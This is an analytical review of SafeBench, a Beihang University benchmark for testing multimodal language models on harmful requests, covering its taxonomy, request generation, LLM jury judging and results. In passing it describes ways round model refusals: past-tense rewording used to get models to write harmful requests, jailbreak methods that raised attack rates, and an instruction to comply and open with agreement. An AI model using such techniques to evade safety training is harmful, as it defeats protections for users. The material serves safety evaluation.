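# Safety evaluation of multimodal language models by Liu Xianglong's group at Beihang University

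## The group and how SafeBench's test questions were made

SafeBench is a framework for testing whether multimodal large language models (MLLMs) will give harmful answers. These models accept images or sound as well as text and answer in text. Developers usually build one by attaching an image or sound encoder to an existing text-only model, called the backbone language model, which composes the reply. A safety benchmark has a fixed set of harmful requests and a method for deciding whether each answer is safe. The most commonly reported result is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get an answer judged unsafe.

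SafeBench comes from Liu Xianglong's group at Beihang University in Beijing. Liu is a professor and vice dean at Beihang and deputy director of the State Key Laboratory of Complex and Critical Software Environment. Aishan Liu, now an associate professor at Beihang, finished a doctorate there in 2021 with Liu Xianglong as one of two supervisors. Zonghao Ying, SafeBench's first author, is a doctoral student whose personal page, *Elwood's website*, lists Liu Xianglong and Dacheng Tao as advisers. Tao, a co-author, is at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

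Before language models, the group mostly tested image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures, against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors. An early testing platform, described in Beihang University's *项目简介* ("project introduction"), also covered speech recognition and text analysis. Shiyu Tang and colleagues, including Liu Xianglong and Aishan Liu, then compared 49 hand-designed network architectures and 1,200 machine-designed ones in *RobustART* (2021). Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021) proposed 23 metrics for classifiers in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*. They complained that researchers relied on simple measures, such as attack success rate and accuracy, that revealed little about where a defence was weak, and that attackers soon broke it. SafeBench makes much the same complaint about how multimodal language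 models are tested.

The *SafeBench* framework appeared as a preprint in October 2024 (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) and in final form in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in January 2026 (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The final version raised the number of open models tested from 15 to 18 and kept the question set at 2,300 text-image pairs. The code and data are public, with links on the project site.

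### What the framework was meant to fix

Ying and colleagues found faults in both the questions and the judging of the safety benchmarks of the time. To make the questions, researchers typically took a list of forbidden topics from OpenAI's or Meta's usage policies, had a single language model or a few people write requests for each topic, and fed keywords from those requests to an image generator. Ying and colleagues thought the resulting questions covered too few kinds of risk, and that many of the requests were too mild to tell a safe model from an unsafe one. To judge the answers, researchers matched stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", used a specially trained classifier, or relied on the opinion of one strong model. SafeBench addresses the judging problem with a jury of five language models that discuss each answer before they vote.

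The name SafeBench causes some confusion because three other projects have used it. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023), in *FigStep*, had already given it to a set of 500 harmful questions for vision-language models, one of the sets that the Beihang researchers compare theirs with. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *SafeBench*, used it for a simulation platform that tests self-driving software in 2,352 dangerous traffic scenarios of eight types. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, opened a SafeBench competition for new safety benchmarks in March 2024. The center received nearly one hundred submissions and paid $250,000 to eight winners, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #53*.

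### From refusals to a list of risks

To supplement company policies, Ying and colleagues asked ten language models what kinds of request they typically refuse and why. The models were Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, InternLM2-Chat-7B, Qwen-7B-Chat, GLM-4-9B-Chat, GPT-4o mini, Mixtral-8x7B, DBRX Instruct, Claude 3 Opus and Grok-2 mini. The researchers chose language models over multimodal ones because a multimodal model's ability to write comes from its language-model backbone. They then merged the answers with the published policies, removed duplicates and separated overlapping risks, which produced 8 categories and 23 sub-categories. They give no explicit rule for this step, so another team starting from the same ten answers might well arrive at different categories.

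| Category | Sub-categories |
|---|---|
| Consultation | medical advice, legal advice, investment advice |
| Confidential information | personal privacy, trade secrets |
| Cybersecurity | penetration testing, exploiting vulnerabilities, malware, hardware security |
| Ethics | bioethics, social ethics |
| Illegal activity | pornography, fraud, intellectual property infringement, child abuse, other illegal acts |
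| Violence | physical harm, psychological harm |
| Inappropriate speech | hate speech, defamation |
| Inappropriate opinions | political opinions, religious opinions, bias |

Asking models what they refuse takes little effort and draws on the habits of several developers at once. But models learn what to refuse in training, and developers base that training on policies much like the ones that Ying and colleagues found too narrow. The answers would therefore miss any harm that no developer had thought to train against. Most of the ten models were text-only, so they were also unlikely to mention risks peculiar to pictures, such as someone using a photograph to work out who a stranger is or where they live. The taxonomy also has no separate headings for some harms that worry developers a good deal, such as biological and chemical weapons or suicide, though requests about them could fall under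 physical harm or illegal acts. Ying and colleagues write that the taxonomy captures risks that may emerge in real use, but they report no test of this, such as sorting logged user requests or reported incidents into the 23 headings and counting those that don't fit.

### Writing and filtering the requests

The same ten models wrote the requests. For each sub-category, the researchers asked every model to write 100, as varied as possible, "for the purpose of safety testing". That gives 1,000 candidates per sub-category and 23,000 in all. Some models refused, and the researchers got around this with simple jailbreaks, which are rewordings that bypass a model's safety training, such as putting the prompt in the past tense.

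GPT-4o then scored every candidate from 1 to 10 on three criteria. Feasibility is whether anyone could carry out or answer the request; a question about paralysing the world's power grid by mind control fails this criterion. Harmfulness is how much damage a full answer could do. Applicability is whether the request makes sense when put to a language model, which rules out asking one whether it has watched adult films. The researchers added the three scores with equal weight, ranked the candidates within each sub-category and kept the top 100.

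One of the paper's examples of a weak candidate is "Should schools ban bullying?", a neutral question that touches on violence. Suppose GPT-4o gave it 10 for feasibility, 1 for harmfulness and 10 for applicability. These scores are invented, but adding them as the paper does gives 21 out of 30. A usable request for help in tormenting a classmate, with 8 on each criterion, gets 24 and ranks above it. The pool of 1,000 candidates probably contains at least 100 such requests, so the bullying question drops out. But a harmful request that is harder to carry out, with scores of 6, 8 and 6, gets 20 and ranks below the bullying question. This can happen because harmfulness is only a third of the total and has no minimum score.

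The filter also ranks requests only against others in the same sub-category. Each sub-category fills its quota of 100 even if its pool is mild, and it is hard to write 100 really dangerous requests for investment advice. This may explain why the researchers' average scores differ by as much as 2.7 points between categories, with the widest gap between consultation and violence. The selected requests may also lack variety, because each request is scored alone and two near-copies of a strong one can both get in.

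### Adding pictures and voices

The group then made an image for each request. Gemma-2-9B, playing a detective who had found a clue to a suspect's intentions, read the request and described how the suspect might picture the subject, leaving out graphic detail. The image generator Stable Diffusion 3 drew the description, and a multimodal model, GLM-4V-9B, checked the result. Its prompt attributed the image to a competitor, presumably to make it more critical, and instructed it to answer "ok" if the image's meaning was closely related to the harmful request and otherwise to suggest changes. Those suggestions went back to Stable Diffusion 3 as a new prompt, and the loop repeated until GLM-4V-9B answered "ok".

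This is more careful than drawing a picture from keywords, and it should exclude images unrelated to their text. But because the picture illustrates the request, the request already contains whatever is dangerous about the pair, and a model could refuse correctly without looking at the image. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSBench*, call this visual leakage. They found it in existing multimodal safety benchmarks and argue that it makes such pairs easy to refuse. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output*, instead pair a harmless text with a harmless image, so that the danger arises only when a model combines the two.

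The researchers converted each request to speech with Parler-TTS, a speech synthesiser, once in a male voice and once in a female one. The wording stays the same, so any difference in a model's answers comes from the voice. The paper gives two sizes for the dataset because it counts both query pairs and separate items. There are 23 sub-categories with 100 requests each, and each request has one image, which makes 2,300 query pairs. Counting the 2,300 texts, 2,300 images and 4,600 recordings separately gives 9,200 items.

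Several models had more than one role in SafeBench. GPT-4o filtered the requests, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Opus helped write them, and GLM-4V-9B approved the images. All four are also among the 21 models tested in the preprint, and five of the ten models that wrote questions are also on the jury. It is hard to guess how this affects the results, since a model may be more or less likely to refuse the kind of request it writes. GLM-4V-9B, at least, is tested only on images it has already understood. The obvious remedy would have been to leave the models that helped build the benchmark out of the test.

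### Is the set broader and better than its predecessors?

Ying and colleagues compare SafeBench with several earlier benchmarks, including those of Gong and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, JailBreakV-28K (a 2024 collection of jailbreak attempts), and the widely known *MM-SafetyBench* by Xin Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023). The counts below come from the Beihang researchers.

| Benchmark | Base queries | Risk categories | Kinds of input | Models tested |
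|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 167 | 9 | 2 | 15 |
| Gong and colleagues | 500 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 1,680 | 13 | 2 | 12 |
| JailBreakV-28K | 2,000 | 16 | 2 | 10 |
| SafeBench | 2,300 | 23 | 3 | 21 |

SafeBench leads in every column, though some of its lead depends on what is counted. The conference version of *MM-SafetyBench* (2024) has more text-image pairs, with 5,040 to SafeBench's 2,300. That is exactly three pairs for each base query, meaning a text request before anyone adds images or attacks. The number of categories depends on how narrowly they are defined. SafeBench has 8 main categories, but it has four sub-categories for cybersecurity alone. The addition of speech is a real extension, and the researchers describe SafeBench as the first benchmark to cover text, image and audio together. *USB*, by Zheng, Chen and colleagues, has since overtaken SafeBench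 in number of categories, with 61.

The Beihang researchers base their claim of higher quality on a comparison of SafeBench with the FigStep questions, MM-SafetyBench and JailBreakV-28K. They drew 50 requests from each set on each of five shared topics (illegal activity, hate speech, physical harm, fraud and health advice) and scored them for feasibility, harmfulness and applicability. SafeBench scored higher on all three, by as much as 1.3 points.

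SafeBench was almost bound to score higher, because its requests were selected by the same criteria. A request's score can be written as *s* = *q* + *e*, where *q* is its real quality and *e* is the scorer's error. Keeping the top tenth by *s* favours requests with a high *q* but also those with a high *e*, so the average *s* of the selected requests overstates their average *q*. Scoring them again removes the effect of random error but not of the scorer's consistent preferences, and GPT-4o is the only scorer the paper names. The older sets were not filtered this way. Gong and colleagues had GPT-4 write their 500 questions and then read each one to confirm that it broke common safety policies, a manual check that the SafeBench pipeline lacks. The comparison shows that the filter works as designed. To show that the questions are better, the researchers would have needed a measure that was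 not used to select them, such as ratings by people who did not know which set a request came from. The 1.3-point difference is also only about half the gap between SafeBench's own strongest and weakest categories.

A harder problem is deciding what counts as harm. Few people would dispute that malware and child abuse are harmful (Gong and colleagues left out child abuse on ethical grounds), but SafeBench also treats medical, legal and investment advice as risks because a model isn't qualified to give it, and says models should avoid discussing social ethics in detail. A model that lays out the arguments about embryo research would fail that standard, though many users and developers would call its answer useful. Medical, legal and investment advice, bioethics, social ethics, and political and religious opinions make up 7 of the 23 sub-categories, or 700 of the 2,300 pairs. On those pairs,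 a low attack success rate may reflect a developer's preference for caution as much as safety, so it would be sensible to report it separately.

Ying and colleagues acknowledge three limits. They had no models that could take sound together with all the other kinds of input, so they could not fully test such combinations. For legal and ethical reasons, they left out some extreme material, including malicious requests about national leaders under political opinions, so scores on that topic cover only part of it. And 100 requests per sub-category may not capture the variety of what people ask. These were the 100 that GPT-4o ranked highest, but even with a random draw of that size, a measured rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, which is too coarse to separate two similar models on a single kind of risk. Wang, Tian and colleagues also point out in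 *SDEval* that published, fixed datasets can fall behind newer models and end up in training data.

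## How a jury of language models judges the answers

Four months before SafeBench appeared, four of the researchers behind it tested OpenAI's GPT-4o. In *Unveiling the Safety of GPT-4o* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024), they ran four automatic judges on the same answers and got very different results. The table gives GPT-4o's ASR on two topics from Gong and colleagues' FigStep set, with 50 questions per topic.

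| Judge | How it decides | Financial advice | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | looks for stock refusal phrases | 94% | 86% |
| Llama Guard | a small model trained to classify answers as safe or unsafe | 0% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | follows a written prompt and sees only the answer | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | follows a written prompt and sees the request and the answer | 6% | 34% |

String matching counts an answer as unsafe unless it contains a phrase from a list, such as "I cannot" or "unethical". A refusal that uses different words, or an answer that offers harmless general tips about saving, therefore counts as unsafe. The list also includes "never" and "is not", so a harmful answer containing either would pass as a refusal. Llama Guard defines unsafe answers so narrowly that it lets nearly everything through. ChatGPT is given only the answer, not the request, so it can't tell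 what the answer would help with. It also sometimes marked a bare apology as unsafe.

The researchers considered GPT-4o the most accurate of the four and relied on it for their figures, but they had no human labels for the written answers to confirm this. GPT-4o also graded its own answers. *MLLMGuard*, another test suite for multimodal models, criticises this practice because GPT-4V, OpenAI's earlier vision model, tends to favour its own answers. A smaller problem is that the prompt allows a verdict of "safe" only if the answer is both related to the request and free of unsafe content, so, read literally, it classes a harmless but off-topic answer as unsafe.

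The choice of judge can reverse a comparison between models. When ChatGPT judged the answers to plain written requests about illegal activity, GPT-4V had an ASR of 71.5% and GPT-4o had 18.5%, which makes GPT-4o look much safer. When GPT-4o judged the same answers, GPT-4V had the lower ASR, at 1.3% compared with 5.9% for GPT-4o.

### The four stages of the jury

In *SafeBench*, five open language models from five developers judge the answers together: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, InternLM2-Chat-7B, Qwen-7B-Chat and GLM-4-9B-Chat. Ying and colleagues call this method the jury deliberation protocol, and it remains in the journal version.

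Each juror first receives a persona: a wise elder, a middle-aged person concerned with justice, a perceptive career woman, a compassionate counsellor or a blunt business professional. The researchers expect this variety to reduce bias.

Each juror then independently reads the request and the tested model's answer. Its prompt lists criteria that follow the SafeBench taxonomy and includes an instruction to think step by step. The juror returns a verdict (0 for acceptable, 1 for unsafe), a safety rating from 1 (least safe) to 5 (safest), and its reasons.

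In the third stage, which has one round, each juror reads the others' verdicts, ratings and reasons, then revises or keeps its own. The majority verdict then decides whether the answer is unsafe, the average of the five ratings becomes the answer's safety score, and the model playing the elder summarises the reasons.

That comes to about eleven model calls per answer, or roughly 25,000 to test one model on all 2,300 query pairs. The researchers therefore ran most of their side experiments on MiniBench, a sample of 500 pairs covering 10 risk types.

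### From verdicts to scores

SafeBench has two summary measures. For *n* query pairs, the attack success rate is

ASR = 100% × (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ) / *n*

where *v* is 1 if the jury finds an answer unsafe and 0 if it doesn't. The Safety Risk Index (SRI) uses the ratings instead. Despite its name, a higher SRI means a safer model. Its printed formula is

SRI = 100 × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

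where *s* is the safety score of each answer.

Suppose the jurors vote 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 on an answer and rate it 1, 2, 2, 4 and 4. The answer counts as unsafe by three votes to two, and its average rating is 2.6. ASR counts it the same as an answer that all five jurors voted unsafe, while SRI preserves some of the difference. Ying and colleagues compare two answers to a question about bomb-making, one that gives detailed instructions and one that only refers the user to a book. Both raise the ASR equally, but the detailed instructions should lower the SRI more.

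The printed SRI formula omits a rescaling step mentioned in the text, so an average rating of 2.6 would give 260 on an index that should run from 0 to 100. The ratings also run from 0 to 5 in the text but from 1 to 5 in the jurors' prompt. The most likely explanation is that the researchers divided the average rating by 5 and multiplied by 100, which turns 2.6 into 52, but this is an inference.

The published scores fit this. In a test with spoken requests, with 50 answers for each risk type, all 80 SRI values are multiples of 0.4, the amount one rating point on one answer would contribute. This also suggests that each answer had a whole-number score, since averages of five ratings would normally produce finer steps. If so, the 2.6 in the example would have become a 3 before it entered the index.

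If the inference is right, the SRI can't fall below 20, which is the score of a model that gets the lowest rating on every answer. A score of 60 is then the middle of the scale, so it looks better than it is.

### Does the jury agree with people?

To check the jury, the researchers had five volunteers label models' answers to MiniBench. The jury's verdicts matched the human labels with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, higher than any other judging method they compared. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

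κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which two raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Suppose people find 20 of 100 answers unsafe. A judge that calls everything safe agrees with them on 80 answers, but chance agreement is also 80%, so its kappa is 0. A judge that flags 20 answers, 18 of them correctly, agrees with people on 96. Chance agreement is then 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, and kappa is 0.28 / 0.32, or about 0.88.

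A kappa of 0.89 therefore means few errors, and it is direct evidence of accuracy because the jury's verdicts were compared with labels from human volunteers. But it is a single figure from a small group. Ying and colleagues don't report how often the volunteers agreed with one another, how they merged the five sets of labels, or which models wrote the answers. If most answers were plain refusals or full compliance, they were fairly easy to judge. Even an accurate jury can overstate the ASR of a very safe model, because if one answer in a hundred is unsafe, one false alarm per hundred answers doubles the measured rate.

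A second experiment compared each juror's verdicts before and after deliberation with the final verdict. Average kappa rose from 0.37 to 0.61, with increases for all five jurors. Gemma-2-9B had the highest kappa before deliberation, at 0.45. The researchers take the rise as evidence that discussion reduces individual bias.

The rise alone doesn't show that, because jurors who simply gave in to the majority would produce it too. Part of the rise also comes from how agreement is measured, since each revised vote is compared with a final verdict that is the majority of those same votes. Five people voting by tossing fair coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, for a kappa of 0.375.

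The two experiments are more persuasive together. If the final verdict nearly always matches the human labels, then jurors who move towards it are mostly moving towards the right answer. But this argument depends on the 0.89 and on both experiments using similar answers. A more direct check would have been to also compare a majority vote taken before the discussion with the human labels.

### What the jurors see and whom they judge

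The jurors are text-only models that receive the request and the answer but no image. This matters little for most of SafeBench, where the request alone is harmful. The missing image matters more when an answer depends on it, as when a model names a stranger in a photograph, and would make the jury a poor choice for Wang and colleagues' pairs of harmless texts and images.

The wording of the criteria is a more serious problem. One criterion is whether an answer "touches on" controversial topics in bioethics or social ethics, and another is whether it "involves" subjects such as malware or penetration testing. Taken literally, these criteria make even advice on defending a computer against malware unsafe, but the jurors don't seem to apply them that way. In the paper's example, a model that responded to a request about ransomware by explaining how to protect against it got a verdict of 0 and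 the top rating of 5. That is reassuring about cybersecurity, but there is no similar example for ethics, where the taxonomy discourages detailed discussion. If the volunteers worked from the same criteria, the kappa of 0.89 would be evidence that the jury applies them as people do, but not that the criteria are sensible.

All five jurors also helped to write the requests, and several are related to models they judge. Bunny-v1.1 is built on the juror Llama-3-8B. Qwen-VL-Chat shares a backbone family with the juror Qwen-7B-Chat, and GLM-4V-9B comes from the same family as the juror GLM-4-9B-Chat. Google makes both the juror Gemma-2-9B and the Gemini models under test. A juror might be lenient towards answers that resemble its own. The other four can outvote it, which is an advantage over using a single judge, but they read its arguments before they vote. Recounting the votes without the related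 juror would show whether this matters and would take almost no extra work.

### Evidence from other judges, debates and juries

In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) made the comparison that SafeBench lacks. They collected 11,100 answers from 11 model configurations, most of them to jailbreak attempts and the rest to plain harmful requests, and had people score each answer for safety. Their automatic judge uses one language model in three roles. A critic argues that an answer is unsafe, a defender disputes this, and a judge decides.

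| Judge | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-14B, three rounds of debate | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-14B, one round of debate | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-14B, no debate | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with debate | 0.52 |
| ShieldGemma-9B, a trained safety classifier | 0.35 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B, a trained safety classifier | about 0 |

This is good evidence that discussion can make small models more accurate, since accuracy was measured against human opinion and not agreement among the models. Most of the gain came in the first round, and accuracy fell slightly after the third, so it is reasonable for SafeBench to use only one round. Lin and colleagues also warn that, without human labels, an apparent improvement may only be one judge conforming to another. An important difference is that the defender in their debate has to argue the other side, while SafeBench's jurors can simply agree with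 one another.

None of these judges reaches 0.89, not even GPT-4o, and SafeBench's jurors are closer in size to the weaker debaters. The sets aren't directly comparable, because Lin and colleagues deliberately included many jailbreak attempts, which often get partial or disguised answers, while SafeBench's main test uses plain requests. Still, it would be unwise to expect 0.89 when researchers use the jury on jailbreak attempts, as the Beihang group does in one side experiment.

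The low scores of the two trained classifiers don't prove that specialised judges are inaccurate in general either. *MLLMGuard* reports that a small evaluator trained for its own tests was significantly more accurate than GPT-4.

A jury has a further weakness that a single judge can't have. Voting removes errors only when jurors make different ones. Researchers measure this with an effective number of votes:

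*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

where *r* is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Five judges with unrelated errors count as five votes, and five judges with identical errors count as one.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measures how strongly errors correlate among five small open models similar to SafeBench's jurors. They include Gemma-2-9B, which is on the jury, and newer Llama and Qwen models. On 300 pairs of answers from a safety dataset, the average error correlation was 0.29, which made the five judges equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.29), or about 2.3 independent votes. The average judge picked the better answer 65% of the time, and the majority did so 69% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 76% of the time. Unlike SafeBench's jurors, these judges didn't deliberate, and they chose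 between two answers rather than deciding whether one was unsafe, but the result suggests that SafeBench's five votes also amount to considerably fewer than five independent ones.

Stronger jurors wouldn't necessarily help. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on the safety pairs. The three models averaged 71% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.60, and their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

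Evidence is mixed on whether a panel beats its best member. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on three tasks that required working out what follows from a short text or what best explains it. The nine judges together were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes. The panel matched the best single judge on one task and trailed it by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points on the other two. On one of the tasks, even unanimous verdicts were wrong about 9% of the time. The first five judges supplied 90% of the panel's independent votes, so SafeBench would gain little from a larger jury.

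By contrast, in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, a panel of 21 judges outperformed every individual judge, even though their errors overlapped so much that they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Errors were more correlated between judges from the same model family (0.53) than between judges from different families (0.34), and changing the prompt added little compared with using a model from another family. This supports SafeBench's choice of models from five developers and casts doubt on how much its personas add. However, Hossain and colleagues found no consistent family effect, so using models from different families does not guarantee that judges will make different errors.

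The most pessimistic results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of four automated safety judges against 6,642 human-labelled answers. On a balanced part of the set, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. For some kinds of request they were nearly unanimous and still wrong, and averaging their scores didn't solve the problem. But people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. This left out the obvious refusals, which any judge gets right, so accuracy on an ordinary mix of answers would be higher. The four judges also didn't discuss the answers with one another before scoring them.

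Both these studies of safety judges recommend keeping some human labels. Hossain and colleagues suggest a small trusted sample to show how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses human labels to correct the ASR, multiplying it by the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful. If a jury flags 40% of a model's answers and people confirm four in five of those, the corrected rate is 32%. This removes false alarms but doesn't count harmful answers that the jury missed, so people would also have to label some of the answers it passed as safe.

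## What the group's tests found across commercial and open models

In their main comparison in 2024, Ying and colleagues tested six commercial and 15 open models on the 2,300 query pairs, using the jury's verdicts without correcting them against human labels. The commercial models had an average ASR of about 2% and the open models about 28%, a gap of 26.4 percentage points. All 21 models are now old, so the scores are no guide to current products. The journal version repeats the conclusion that safety problems were widespread. The table gives the preprint's results for 13 of the models.

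| Model | Access | ASR | Weakest category (ASR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | commercial | 0.7% | cybersecurity (3.8%) |
| GPT-4o mini | commercial | 0.8% | cybersecurity (2.3%) |
| Phi-3-Vision | open | 1.2% | illegal activity (4.2%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | commercial | 2.6% | cybersecurity (11.0%) |
| GPT-4o | commercial | 3.4% | cybersecurity (17.0%) |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | open | 3.7% | confidential information (9.0%) |
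| Qwen-VL-Chat | open | 10.4% | cybersecurity (24.8%) |
| GLM-4V-9B | open | 12.2% | violence (23.5%) |
| InternVL | open | 21.9% | cybersecurity (41.0%) |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | open | 36.4% | violence (66.5%) |
| ShareGPT4V | open | 38.8% | violence (67.0%) |
| CogVLM | open | 47.1% | violence (75.0%) |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | open | 55.1% | violence (83.5%) |

ASR varied far more among the open models than between the open and commercial averages. Phi-3-Vision, a small Microsoft model, had a lower ASR than GPT-4o and both Gemini models, while Qwen2-VL-2B gave unsafe answers to more than half the requests. Being open therefore did not in itself make a model unsafe. Differences in size and filtering may also have affected the comparison. The open models had between 2 and 25.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the commercial ones were probably much larger in most cases. A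 company can also add filters to a model it offers as a service, whereas the researchers ran the open models with their default settings.

Small differences near the top of the table don't mean much. Each ASR is the simple average of a model's rates in the eight main categories, so violence, with 200 query pairs, counts as much as illegal activity, with 500. Counting every pair equally gives GPT-4o, Phi-3.5-Vision and both Gemini models almost the same rate, about 4%. Phi-3-Vision's rate rises to 1.7%, still clearly below GPT-4o's but no longer below Claude 3 Opus's 1.6%.

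### Differences between kinds of risk

Averaged over all 21 models, the ASR was highest for cybersecurity (33.1%) and violence (32.4%) and lowest for consultation (7.4%) and inappropriate opinions (11.5%). Part of the difference comes from the questions, since the consultation requests were the mildest by the researchers' own quality scores. The low ASR there is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

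The commercial models almost never gave unsafe answers about violence, with an ASR of at most 0.5%. Their unsafe answers were mainly about cybersecurity, which accounted for 68 of GPT-4o's 92. Security questions are hard to classify as safe or unsafe because defenders and attackers often need the same information, and the jurors' criteria for them are broad. A security professional might consider some of those 68 answers ordinary advice. Having people label a few dozen answers would have settled whether GPT-4o was really less safe than the smaller GPT-4o mini.

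The preprint contains errors, though none affects the broad result. Its text and results table disagree in several places, and the table is more reliable because its averages mostly match its own category figures. Ying and colleagues call ShareGPT4V the least safe open model, though three others had a higher ASR, and Phi-3.5-Vision the safest, though Phi-3-Vision did better. They give 32.4% as the average for confidential information, but that is the average for violence, and the correct figure is 23.1%. They also put the highest ASR for consultation at 0.3%, when Qwen2-VL-2B reached 27.7%. The table has at least one error too, since it lists CogVLM's SRI as 69.9 but the model's eight category scores average 64.0.

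### Newer versions were sometimes less safe

Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Chat had an ASR of 10.4%, while its successor, Qwen2-VL-7B, had 36.4%. Phi-3.5-Vision was also slightly less safe than Phi-3-Vision. Ying and colleagues conclude that among open models, better general performance often came with weaker safety. They also compare models from different developers. Qwen2-VL-7B outperformed MiniCPM-V 2.6 on general tests, and MiniCPM-V 2.6 outperformed GLM-4V-9B, but their SRI scores were in the reverse order, at 71.8, 74.9 and 89.3 respectively.

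This is weak evidence for a general trade-off because it covers only two families and two other models, and the general rankings come from the developers of Qwen2-VL and MiniCPM-V, who each ranked their own model first. The commercial models show no such pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more capable and slightly safer than Claude 3 Opus, and the two Gemini models were about equally safe. The Qwen result does show that a developer can't assume a new version will be as safe as the old one.

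Qwen-VL-Chat, an older model, probably looked safe on plain requests because it refused them, not because it was too weak to write a useful harmful answer. When the researchers applied three published jailbreak methods to requests from MiniBench, their smaller test set, its ASR rose to between 50% and 68%. MiniCPM-V 2.6 and Bunny-v1.1, which had been much less safe on plain requests, ended up in about the same range. So Qwen-VL-Chat could produce harmful answers, and its refusals were easy to overcome.

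The size of the increase is less certain. Ying and colleagues describe the starting rates as MiniBench results, but they are identical to the averages for the full set. Other models scored 7 to 12 points lower on MiniBench than on the full set. All nine rates under attack are even whole percentages, which suggests about 50 answers per test, too few to rank the three models.

### Multimodal models and their backbones

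Ying and colleagues next compared seven multimodal models with their six backbones. All except Yi-VL-6B had a higher attack success rate than their backbone. Four of the backbones had rates near zero in every category.

The researchers suggest that training a language model to handle images may weaken its earlier safety training, and that the image itself gives a harmful request another way to reach the model. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, because a multimodal model differs from its backbone in both its training and its input. Giving the multimodal models the same requests without an image would have isolated the effect of training.

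Other comparisons do suggest that training matters. Qwen2-VL-7B and MiniCPM-V 2.6 share the backbone Qwen2-7B, yet MiniCPM-V 2.6 was somewhat safer. Although Qwen-7B was less safe than Qwen2-7B, the multimodal model built on Qwen-7B was much safer than one built on Qwen2-7B. A developer who tests only the backbone could therefore badly misjudge the safety of the finished product. The results appear only as charts, so the size of each difference is hard to judge.

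### Larger models were safer within two families

To test the effect of size, the researchers compared two pairs of models, each from one developer and one generation.

| Family | Size (parameters) | ASR on MiniBench | ASR on the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 2 billion | 43.1% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2-VL | 7 billion | 25.8% | 36.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna | 7 billion | 31.7% | 40.6% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna | 13 billion | 15.0% | 21.7% |

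The larger model was safer by 17 to 19 points in both families and on both sets of questions, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But two pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and size matters less than other differences between models. CogVLM, with 17 billion parameters, was the second least safe model tested, and Phi-3-Vision, with 4.2 billion, was the safest open one. Ying and colleagues attribute the Phi result to Microsoft's emphasis on high-quality training data. This explanation is plausible, but they took it from Microsoft's documentation and didn't test it. GPT-4o mini is another counterexample if it is smaller than GPT-4o, as its name implies.

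### Matching images drew more unsafe answers

The image experiment is the most informative of the group's side experiments because it changed only the image. The researchers paired each written request with six kinds of image: solid black, solid white, random noise, an unrelated picture, a picture drawn from keywords, and the picture from SafeBench's own pipeline. The SafeBench pictures produced the highest ASR. In one example, LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B gave harmful instructions in response to a request about ransomware only when it received the SafeBench picture.

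This partly answers Hu and colleagues' criticism of visual leakage in benchmarks like this one. A model could refuse nearly all of SafeBench's requests based on the text alone, but in practice the picture changed how often models refused. A benchmark with blank images would have made these models look safer than they were. Still, the models may not have combined text and image to work out the meaning, since a relevant picture might only encourage a model to talk about the subject.

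Images unrelated to the request had inconsistent effects across models. Of the four unrelated kinds, black images produced the highest ASR in CogVLM and the lowest in LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B, while MiniCPM-V 2.6 and ShareGPT4V were about equally safe with all four. The experiment had no condition without an image, so it doesn't show whether adding just any image makes a model less safe. These results, too, appear only as a chart.

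### Spoken requests

For speech, the researchers tested three models that accept sound, using 500 spoken requests in each voice.

| Model and input | ASR, male voice | ASR, female voice |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-Omni, speech | 31.8% | 31.2% |
| Qwen-Audio, speech | 29.4% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio, speech | 12.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio, speech and text | 58.2% | 58.0% |

The speaker's voice made little difference. Ying and colleagues report a maximum gap of 2 points, but the gap for Qwen2-Audio is 3, which is still small enough to be chance. The newer Qwen model was safer in the audio tests, unlike in the image tests.

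Ying and colleagues take the jump to 58% as evidence that combining kinds of input creates serious weaknesses. But the added text was an instruction to answer and to open with a word of agreement, a well-known way of getting models to comply, and it might have worked just as well as part of the recording. To measure the effect of combining speech and text, the researchers would have needed a run with neutral text, and ideally another with the same instruction spoken aloud. The experiment shows that Qwen2-Audio's refusals were fragile, but it doesn't establish whether mixing inputs contributed.

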